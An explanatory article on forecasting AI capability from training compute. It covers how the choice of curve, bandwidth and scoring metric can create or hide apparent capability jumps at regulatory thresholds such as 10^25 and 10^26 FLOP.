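# Estimating and extrapolating AI capability jumps across training-compute thresholds: how the choice of curve and bandwidth changes the answer

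## Training compute, capability scores and what counts as a jump

Analysts forecast AI capability from training compute by plotting models' performance against the computation used to train them, fitting a curve through the points, and extending it to estimate how larger training runs will perform. Developers have increased the computation used to train their leading models roughly four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and larger models have generally performed better. It is less clear whether the improvement is steady. Researchers have reported abilities that seem to appear abruptly above a certain scale, and if capability does jump at some level of compute, a forecast from smaller models will be too low. But analysts infer jumps from fitted curves, and different curves through the same points give different answers, including jumps that the underlying relationship does not contain.

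### Training compute and the log scale

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People often confuse this total with the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) give an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips one week, or 5,300 chips ten weeks.

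Training compute spans many orders of magnitude, so analysts plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. A run of 10^25 FLOP is plotted at 25 and a run of 10^26 FLOP at 26, one decade apart. Doubling a run's compute moves it 0.3 decades to the right. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs move about 0.6 decades a year, so a full decade takes around 20 months.

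There is some dispute over which operations to count in the total. Most of the computation goes into pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the later phases used little compute when they wrote, usually around 1% of the pre-training figure. But they also cite estimates that these later enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, or 0.7 to 1.3 decades on the log scale. Two models at the same point on the horizontal axis can therefore differ in capability by as much as a decade of compute would normally produce, and anyone estimating a jump has to allow for scatter of that size.

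### Capability scores

The vertical axis measures capability. One possible measure is loss, the size of a model's prediction errors, which falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows. But forecasters mostly care whether a model can do particular tasks, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores follow compute less smoothly than loss does, and they have a floor and a ceiling. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing scores about 25%, and a model that already answers everything correctly cannot show further improvement.

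The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets round the floor and the ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the item response theory that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

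$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores about 88%, and one two units below scores about 12%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once (1,324 of them in the paper, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks). Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, so long as other models and benchmarks link them.

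The zero point and unit of this scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them using one benchmark, WinoGrande, and the published ECI uses a rescaled version. Rescaling changes the number of points in a jump but cannot create or remove one. More importantly, the method does not use training compute. If it had assumed a smooth link between compute and capability, the scores would have been useless for testing whether the link is smooth. The method's main simplification is to reduce capability to a single number. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a multimodal one, so a sudden gain in one skill could barely show in the overall score.

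Another common measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The two measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for about 85% of the variation between models in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85).

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is a chosen level of training compute at which an analyst tests for a change or a legal duty begins. The best-known legal threshold is in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore "systemic risk", once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is unchanged in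 the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated at 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The threshold may change, because Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it when technical progress requires it, and experts and EU governments have asked for an update. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that the Commission had not committed itself as of April 2026.

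The usual training-compute threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced it, requiring developers to notify the federal government of models above that level. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but state laws still use the threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would also use the 10^26 threshold, was still pending in late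 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

These thresholds need not mark any change in the models. If the Commission moved its threshold to 10^26, some companies' duties would change even though their models' abilities stayed the same. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on largely practical grounds: developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can verify it, and it tracks cost, so small firms escape the burden. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want the threshold to serve as an initial filter, followed by closer tests of each model. Such a filter works even if capability rises smoothly with compute.

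### Jumps, kinks and steep rises

This kind of analysis borrows from regression discontinuity, a statistical design that estimates how much an outcome jumps when another variable, called the running variable, crosses a threshold. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 80 on an entrance test. Applicants who score 79 and 80 are much alike, so a sudden difference in their later earnings probably reflects the scholarship. The test score is the running variable in this example. In the AI case, the running variable is log training compute and the outcome is a capability score.

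Write $X$ for log training compute, $Y$ for the capability score and $c$ for the threshold, which is 25 for the European line. $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average score of models whose log compute is $x$. The jump is then

$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \; - \; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x].$$

The first term is the value the average score approaches as compute falls towards the threshold, and the second is the value the score approaches as compute rises towards it. If the two are equal, $\tau$ is zero and there is no jump, however fast capability is rising.

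This meaning of "jump" is narrower than the everyday one. Ho and colleagues, for example, measure progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", each about one unit on their scale. Such a jump is the distance between two models, and capability could have risen quite evenly across it.

A kink is an abrupt change in the slope of the curve with no break in its level. In an invented example, three curves of score against log compute follow the same path up to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, gaining 5 points per decade of compute and reaching 45 at the threshold. The first curve then jumps from 45 to 53, a jump of 8 points, and continues at its old rate. The second continues from 45 without a gap but now gains 15 points per decade, which is a kink. The third also has no gap, so its jump at the threshold is exactly zero, but it rises so steeply from 45 that it joins the first curve by 10^25.1 FLOP and follows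 it from there.

The third curve differs from the first only between 10^25 and about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, so if no developer has trained a model in that range, the two curves fit the data equally well. The analyst therefore has to assume how sharply a continuous curve can bend, and the size of the estimated jump depends on that assumption. The distinction matters a good deal for claims that something special happens at the threshold itself, but for some purposes it hardly matters, since a company that triples its compute gains the extra points either way.

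### Three questions that need separate answers

People who ask whether capability "jumps" at some level of training compute may want to know whether there is a jump at that threshold, how large it is, or what score to expect from a model trained with 10 or 100 times more compute.

The invented curve with the 8-point jump reaches 63 at 10^27 FLOP, while the one with a kink but no jump reaches 75. An analyst who used the jump to predict later scores would have expected the wrong curve to be higher.

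Models trained with slightly less or slightly more compute than the threshold provide direct evidence of whether the score jumps there and by how much. Predicting the score at 100 times the threshold compute requires extrapolating the curve into a range with no models, and measurements at the threshold don't determine the curve's path in that range.

Even estimates at a point need enough models near it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that in April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and only two above 10^26. An analyst could then have attempted a test at the European line of 10^25, but would have had almost no models to average above the American line of 10^26. The relative gap should narrow, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the European line and 81 above the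 American one. However, they extrapolate from a database that leaves out many smaller models.

### Two kinds of error

An estimate of a jump can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the error that would remain if the analyst repeated the study many times with fresh sets of models and averaged the answers. Variance is how much the answer would vary from one set to the next. The choice of curve and the choice of data affect both.

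The functional form is the family of curves that an analyst assumes. A straight line will be biased wherever the true relationship bends. A polynomial adds higher powers of $x$ to the line, and its degree is the highest power it includes. A polynomial of degree 2 can turn once, and one of degree 5 can turn up to four times. This flexibility lets the curve follow real bends, but also noise in the data. At a threshold, where the data on each side end, such a curve can swing widely.

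The analyst also chooses how much data to use. A global fit uses all the models on one or both sides of the threshold, so a system trained with 10^21 FLOP helps determine the estimate at 10^25. A local linear estimator fits a straight line on each side using only nearby models, usually giving the closest ones more weight. The bandwidth is the distance from the threshold within which models count. For example, a bandwidth of half a decade around 10^25 keeps only models between about 3.2 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A wider bandwidth reduces variance by including more models, but it tends to increase bias because a straight line is less likely to fit a longer stretch of the curve well.

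Both kinds of error would cause practical problems under one proposal for safer training. A developer would pause a training run at intervals to test the unfinished model. The developer would test more often as the model's performance neared that of the best existing model, and training would stop automatically if the results showed a discontinuity. The running variable here is the compute used so far in a single run, and the points on the chart are successive states of one model.

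A false alarm would halt an expensive run for no reason, and a few of them would tempt the developer to loosen the test. If the test missed a real jump, training would continue on a model with abilities that nobody had examined. Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%, so the proposal includes a correction for the number of tests. A harder problem is that when the developer has to decide, all the data lie on one side of the possible jump. The upper limit in the definition of $\tau$ requires results from beyond the break, so no test can find a jump until the run has gone some way past it.

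## How the assumed curve changes a forecast from compute

Suppose a developer tests two models on a benchmark. The model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 10%, and the one trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 20%. To forecast the score at 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, or at 10^26, the American one, an analyst has to draw a curve through these two points and extend it. Four common curves all pass exactly through both points:

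| Curve | Score at 10^23.5 | Score at 10^25 | Score at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in the error rate | 15.1% | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Straight line in log compute | 15.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Logistic | 14.3% | 36.0% | 55.9% |
| Exponential in log compute | 14.1% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Under each curve, a different measure of improvement stays constant for every tenfold increase in compute. Under the power law, each increase removes a ninth of the remaining errors, so the error rate falls from 90% to 80%, then to 71.1% and 63.2%. The straight line adds 10 percentage points to the score each time. The logistic multiplies the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 2.25, and the exponential doubles the score.

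The curves lie within about one point of each other at 10^23.5 FLOP, midway between the two models, but are 43 points apart at 10^26 FLOP. Testing a third model at the midpoint would hardly help the analyst choose a curve, because a 500-question test has a sampling error of about 1.6 points at that score.

The wrong curve can also produce an apparent jump. If the logistic is correct but the analyst has drawn the straight line, models at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP will score 36%, six points above the forecast. The logistic has no break, so the six points come entirely from the choice of curve, but the analyst might mistake them for a jump in capability at the threshold.

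### What each curve takes for granted

Researchers usually apply a power law to something that falls as compute grows, such as loss or the error rate. With a floor, the formula is

$$y = a + bC^{-c},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are free parameters that the analyst estimates. The floor $a$ is the error that no amount of compute removes, $b$ sets the overall size of the rest, and $c$ sets how fast it shrinks. An analyst who extends this curve assumes that the part above the floor will keep shrinking by the same proportion with every decade.

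The power law in the table has its error floor fixed at zero, which leaves two free parameters. If half the questions were beyond any model, the floor would be 50%. A curve refitted with that floor still passes through both points, but its accuracy forecasts drop to 27.5% and 33.1%.

The floor is often just as uncertain in real data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted two formulas for loss to the same public collection of training runs. The estimated floor was 0.45 with one formula and 0.03 with the other, yet both explained more than 99% of the variation in held-out runs within the fitted range. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data could not distinguish a permanent floor from a part of the loss that was still slowly shrinking.

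A straight line in log compute, $y = a + b\log_{10} C$, has two free parameters and assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. This assumption must eventually fail on a test with a maximum of 100%, although the line in the example doesn't reach 100% until 10^32 FLOP. It is easier to defend for an index with no ceiling, such as the ECI.

The exponential also has two parameters, but it passes 100% much sooner, at about 10^26.3 FLOP. It makes sense only for measures without a ceiling, such as the time horizon.

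A sigmoid levels off at both ends. Its general form is

$$y = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta \log_{10} C),$$

where $y_0$ is the lowest score, $L$ is the distance from there to the ceiling, $\beta$ sets the steepness and $a$ shifts the curve left or right. That makes four free parameters. The logistic in the table fixes the lowest score at 0% and the ceiling at 100%, which leaves two. Any sigmoid of this kind is symmetric, so gains slow down after the halfway point exactly as they sped up before it. In the example, the halfway point is at about 10^25.7 FLOP, far beyond either observation.

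The choice of ceiling affects the logistic forecast even more than the power-law forecast. With a ceiling of 50%, the logistic forecasts 32.0% at 10^25 FLOP and 41.3% at 10^26, the latter nearly 15 points lower than the earlier logistic forecast. Scores of 10% and 20% provide almost no evidence about which ceiling is right.

Near its ceiling, a logistic curve behaves like a power law in the error rate. The two forecasts differ so much because each tenfold increase in compute eventually removes about 56% of the remaining errors on the logistic, compared with 11% on the power law.

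A broken power law allows the rate of improvement to change along the way. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed it as a general formula for machine learning, borrowing a shape that astrophysicists already used. With one break, it is

$$y = a + bC^{-c}\,\big[1 + (C/d)^{1/w}\big]^{-sw}.$$

Here $C$ can stand for compute, training data or whatever else the developer increases. If the floor is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve consists of two nearly straight segments, and $c$ sets the slope of the first. The break has a position $d$, a change of slope $s$ and a width $w$, and a smaller $w$ makes the bend sharper. Each further break adds another square-bracketed factor with its own $d$, $s$ and $w$. With no breaks, the formula is the power law with a floor, which has three free parameters. Each break adds three more, so a curve with one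 break has six and one with two breaks has nine.

A "break" in this curve is a bend where two segments meet. The bend can be sharp enough to be almost a kink, but the curve cannot contain a jump. To imitate one, it would need two breaks close together with a very steep segment between them. The power law, the straight line and the sigmoid are also continuous, so an analyst who fits any of these curves to all the models has ruled out a jump in advance. A real jump could then show up only as a poor fit or a bad forecast.

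### Tests on larger models

The obvious way to choose between curves is to fit them to smaller models and compare their forecasts with the results of larger ones. Caballero and colleagues did this with a public set of scaling experiments. Of the five formulas they compared, the broken power law extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the runner-up was best on 14% and 10%. However, most of these experiments varied the amount of training data, and they do not show how well the formula predicts benchmark accuracy from compute.

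Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained their own models at Apple so they could vary compute while keeping the architecture and data mix the same. They trained each model on 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) per parameter.

They wanted something simpler than the broken power law. An ordinary power law in accuracy would not do, because it can bend only one way. Scores on two of their benchmarks, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, curved upwards at low compute and then flattened. The researchers instead applied the power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy, $Q$:

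$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

This formula has only two free parameters but produces an S-shaped curve. With the example's scores of 10% and 20%, it forecasts 32.5% at 10^25 FLOP and 45.6% at 10^26, between the straight line and the logistic. It assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. That cannot be quite right for a benchmark where some marked answers are wrong, so the researchers also offer a version with a lower ceiling. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

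Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula and a broken power law with one break to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They then predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The two-parameter formula was off by 2.03 percentage points on average, and the six-parameter broken power law by 2.54.

That is a small advantage, since each formula did better on six of the 12 benchmarks. The broken power law was much closer on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, where it missed by 0.4 points and the simpler formula missed by 2.6. But it also made the biggest errors, missing by 8.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 5.6 points on ARC-Easy. The simpler formula missed by 5.6 and 1.9 points on those two benchmarks. These mixed results fit the usual trade-off between bias and variance. When the researchers moved the dividing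 line between fitted and held-out runs, the simpler formula was generally steadier, with some exceptions.

Two features of the test made forecasting easier than usual. The forecasts reached only about 0.8 decades of compute beyond the fitted runs, or around 16 months of growth if the compute used for the largest models quadruples each year. All the models also came from one developer using one recipe, whereas a typical chart of capability against compute mixes models from many developers.

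*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a change of recipe matters. It fitted logistic curves and broken power laws that convert a model's loss into its benchmark accuracy, then applied them to model families with different training data and architectures. Both kinds of curve made errors about four times as large on these families as on new runs of the models they were fitted to, even with the correct loss as input each time.

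Hu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to make the forecasts without a fixed formula. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic. The network's forecasts still depend on new training runs resembling old ones. The test was also easier than forecasting a larger model, because the network was given the first 20% of a training run and predicted the same model's scores over the remaining 80%.

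### A test over time

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a mix of models from many developers to estimate what score a developer could hope to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, after fine-tuning and other later improvements. For each of six benchmarks, it estimates the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the estimate is 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems.

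They compared four kinds of boundary. The simplest was a constant, which ignores compute. The binned boundary divided the compute axis into ranges and used a separate constant in each. The other two were a four-parameter sigmoid and a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The researchers did not allow either curve to fall as compute rises.

They fitted each boundary to open-weight models from one period and tested it on models from the next. They did this three times, with periods running up to March 2025. The calibration error measures how far the share of models below the boundary strays from 98%, averaged here over the benchmarks and the three tests:

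| Boundary | Error in the fitted period (percentage points) | Error in the next period (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.12 | 3.60 |
| Binned | 1.66 | 2.81 |
| Spline | 1.83 | 2.41 |
| Sigmoid | 1.84 | 2.21 |

Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only over the range of compute that both covered, specifically to avoid extrapolation. The table therefore shows how well a boundary carries over to newer models at familiar levels of compute. It is not evidence that sigmoids extrapolate well to larger training runs. Even at those familiar levels, the sigmoid's lead over the spline is only 0.2 points, and on the study's other measure of accuracy the two are practically tied.

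On MATH Level 5, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than they should have, because developers were getting higher scores from the same compute. The largest models also tend to be recent, so a curve fitted to models of different ages can overstate the effect of compute by including gains from better methods.

The binned boundary is flat within each bin and can change abruptly at the edges, so it will usually show a step at every edge even if the true relationship is smooth. An apparent jump at 10^25 FLOP may therefore appear only because the analyst put an edge there.

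### Formulas with several inputs

A single compute figure hides how the developer used the compute. The same budget can train a large model on a little data or a small model on a lot, and the results will differ. The best-known formula that separates the two is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters in the model, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the floor on the loss. The formula has five free parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the formula gives a forecast from compute once the developer has decided how to divide that compute between model size and training tokens.

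Several papers from 2026 modify this formula. The Chinchilla law assumes that adding data reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau and colleagues found otherwise in their data and added one parameter, $k$, to link the two:

$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E.$$

They called this the Skaling law. It is identical to the Chinchilla law when $k$ is 1, but the fitted values of $k$ were between 0.31 and 0.45 on their two main sets of runs.

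In one test, each formula was fitted without the 112 runs that used the most compute, then used to predict their loss. The Skaling law's predictions were off by 0.60% on average and the Chinchilla law's by 2.34%. An ordinary power law with a floor, fitted separately for each ratio of data to model size, was off by 0.99%. So a simple curve in compute can forecast loss quite well if the developer sticks to one ratio.

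Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, were concerned with developers who run short of data and train on the same examples repeatedly. The Chinchilla law cannot distinguish new examples from repeated ones. It also predicts an infinite loss as the data shrink to nothing, when in fact an untrained model does no worse than a known baseline, $L_0$. Bryant and Liu proposed

$$L = \frac{E + L_0 h}{1+h}, \quad \text{where } h = aN^{-\alpha} + bT^{-\beta} + cN^{\gamma}D^{-\delta}.$$

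Here $D$ counts only distinct examples, and $T$ counts every example the model sees, including repeats. The three terms of $h$ represent a model that is too small, trained too briefly, or so large for its data that it memorises the examples. The formula has eight free parameters. As $h$ grows, the loss rises from the floor $E$ to the baseline $L_0$ along a sigmoid in $\log h$. If $h$ were a single power law in compute, the loss would therefore also be a sigmoid in log compute.

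Bryant and Liu tested six formulas on nine collections of runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. Their own formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the original Chinchilla runs, with the highest-compute runs held out, its error was about 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla law and 6.7% for a broken power law. The comparison with the broken power law is a little unfair because they fitted it to a single combined input, so it could not treat model size and data separately. Their formula also did poorly in some tests, such as the one that held out the highest-compute runs from a set of models trained on children's stories, where an older formula had less than half its error.

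*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several inputs, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. A break then becomes a boundary across a surface, and its position along one input can depend on the others. The new formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks.

The Skaling law and Bryant and Liu's formula both predict loss, so forecasting benchmark scores requires a second curve that converts loss to score. Krajewski and colleagues argue against this two-stage approach because errors in the first curve carry over into the second, and they found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better on their models.

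### Why a closer fit can give a worse forecast

A formula that includes a simpler one as a special case can always fit the same data at least as well, if the analyst finds the best parameters. For example, a broken power law can match any power law with a floor if its break is removed. Caballero and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that their formula can closely fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments, and high-order polynomials are similarly flexible. A close fit is therefore expected from a flexible formula, and it may partly reflect noise that will not recur in the next set of models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the binned boundary had the lowest error of the four in the period used for fitting, but both the spline and the sigmoid had lower error in the next period.

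The four curves in the opening example fit their two points perfectly, but even without noise in the scores, they would disagree about the score at 10^26 FLOP. Their forecasts depend on ceilings and bends that have little effect on scores between 10% and 20%.

Videau and colleagues found the same problem in real training runs. On one of their two main sets of runs, the Chinchilla and Skaling laws had similar R² values, 0.992 and 0.998, on held-out runs within the fitted range. But on three runs with about ten times more compute than the largest in that set, the Chinchilla law's error was 5.17% and the Skaling law's was 0.70%. Three runs is a small sample, and on the other main set the two laws had similar errors at the largest scales, 2.46% and 2.31%.

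A curve that fits the data worse can still forecast larger runs more accurately. The same test included the Farseer law, which has nine free parameters. It did worse than the Chinchilla law within the fitted range, with an R² of 0.967, but had a smaller error on the three largest runs, at 3.98%. Its forecasts also varied much more when the sample of runs used for fitting changed.

Adding parameters to a curve does not reliably improve or worsen its forecasts. In their 2026 paper, Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with three variants that can approximate the same range of curves. The variants extrapolated less well on most tasks. Since all four were equally flexible, the researchers attribute the difference to the full formula's built-in restrictions, which favour the shapes that training results tend to follow.

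A good way to test a curve for forecasting is to fit it only to smaller models and then measure its errors on the largest ones. Caballero and colleagues recommended this in 2022 for choosing the number of breaks. Randomly held-out models are a weaker test because most of them lie between models the analyst used to fit the curve.

### Breaks beyond the data

Even a curve that passes this test can fail if the relationship changes at a higher level of compute. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and found that performance began to improve much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. Their formula predicted later results accurately only when the runs used to fit it included some with at least 720 examples, well past that point.

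They then tested whether noise caused the failure by generating noiseless data from the fitted curve, as if they had averaged an unlimited number of training runs. The forecast still failed until the data included points at about 415 examples, practically at the break. They concluded that no existing method can predict what happens after a sufficiently sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the largest observation.

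The 2026 extension to several inputs has the same limit. In a similar experiment, Caballero and colleagues found that the forecast worked beyond each break only if the fitted points lay close to that break.

The 2022 paper also reports accurate extrapolations to scales more than 100,000 times larger than any used in the fit. But a forecaster with data only up to 10^25 FLOP cannot tell from the fit alone whether a sharp break occurs above that level.

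Caballero and colleagues found that when data contain a sharp break, observations from well below it are often useless for predicting what happens above it, and they suggested that forecasters could leave them out. But when only one observation lies above the break, the forecaster also needs the earlier ones, because a single point cannot determine a curve.

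## How the choice of metric and too few models can create a jump

A jump can appear on a chart before anyone fits a curve to it, because the points depend on how the evaluator scored the answers and which models they tested. Either choice can make steady improvement look sudden.

### All-or-nothing marking

Suppose the answer to each question is 10 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact match is a scoring rule that gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so the model's expected score is $p^{10}$. In this invented example, $p$ rises by 10 percentage points with every decade of compute:

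| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance that a token is right | Expected exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10^22 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10^23 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 10^24 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10^25 | 90% | 34.9% |

The values in the token column follow a straight line, while the exact-match score hardly changes over two tenfold increases in compute and then more than triples with each of the next two. A line through the scores at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would forecast 7.3% at 10^25. The model would score about 28 percentage points above that forecast, although nothing unusual had happened to it.

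A short test makes the rise look even more abrupt. On 100 questions, the smallest model has a 91% chance of scoring zero and the next smallest has a 55% chance, so an analyst might conclude that both lack the ability. The test would need about 3,100 questions to give the smallest model a 95% chance of getting at least one right.

The curve $p^{10}$ is steep but has no break, so the jump $\tau$ is still zero. Adding a pass mark creates a break. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence in Language Models* (2026) proves that a pass-or-fail metric can switch from 0 to 1 even when the underlying score rises in arbitrarily small steps. If an evaluator counts a model as capable once it reaches 50% on exact match, the verdict in the example changes from fail to pass when $p$ reaches 93.3%, or 96.6% for 20-token answers.

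### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which shaped the argument about sudden abilities, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's charts, scores stay near chance up to some level of compute and then rise well above chance. For GPT-3, that level is 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for three-digit addition and subtraction, and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for four- and five-digit sums. The highest level listed is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, where Google's PaLM model first beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. This is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

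These charts have few points. PaLM's second-largest model used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the rise on Word in Context could have come anywhere in the 0.9 decades of compute between it and the largest model. Wei and colleagues also warned that the compute level at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data might lower it.

They also recognised the problem with exact match. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, because similar rises appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

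Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the metric the main explanation. They assumed that loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, which gives

$$p = \exp\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big), \quad \alpha < 0.$$

For an answer of $L$ tokens, the exact-match score is then about $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about $L(1-p)$. When $L$ is large, the exact-match score rises abruptly as $p$ increases, while the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly. The exact-match formula treats tokens as independent. The researchers acknowledge that this is untrue, but they needed only a rough match to the published curves.

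"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether the choice of metric can create a jump, using the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. The abrupt rises under exact match became gradual when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

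"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" answers the point about classification by examining multiple-choice grading, which gives a model 1 if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The probability of the correct option can rise steadily for a long time before it overtakes the others and the score changes. Two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on the benchmark. That figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. The rescored answers are better evidence. In a test on LaMDA, another Google model family, the apparent jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

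To screen BIG-Bench for sudden rises, Schaeffer and colleagues used an existing emergence score, which divides the total change by a typical step between neighbouring models:

$$\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

with a minus sign if the worst result comes after the best. In the invented example, the token column scores 4.0 and the exact-match column about 6.0. But a straight line through five models always scores 4, and one through nine models scores 8. Anyone who compares this score between families with different numbers of models may therefore mistake a longer series for a more sudden one.

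Exact match can still be the right metric. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with nine of its ten digits right, so the climb from 3% to 35% is a real increase in usefulness. But it isn't evidence that the model began to learn differently at that level of compute.

### A threshold that survives continuous scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a threshold that changing the metric did not remove. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems.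 On these four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved.

The researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$ on every question. Before the loss fell to 2.2, the models' Brier scores improved but got no better than 0.75. A model can improve that much by becoming less confident in its wrong answers. So a continuous metric can also mislead, because it can improve steadily while a model learns nothing useful about the questions.

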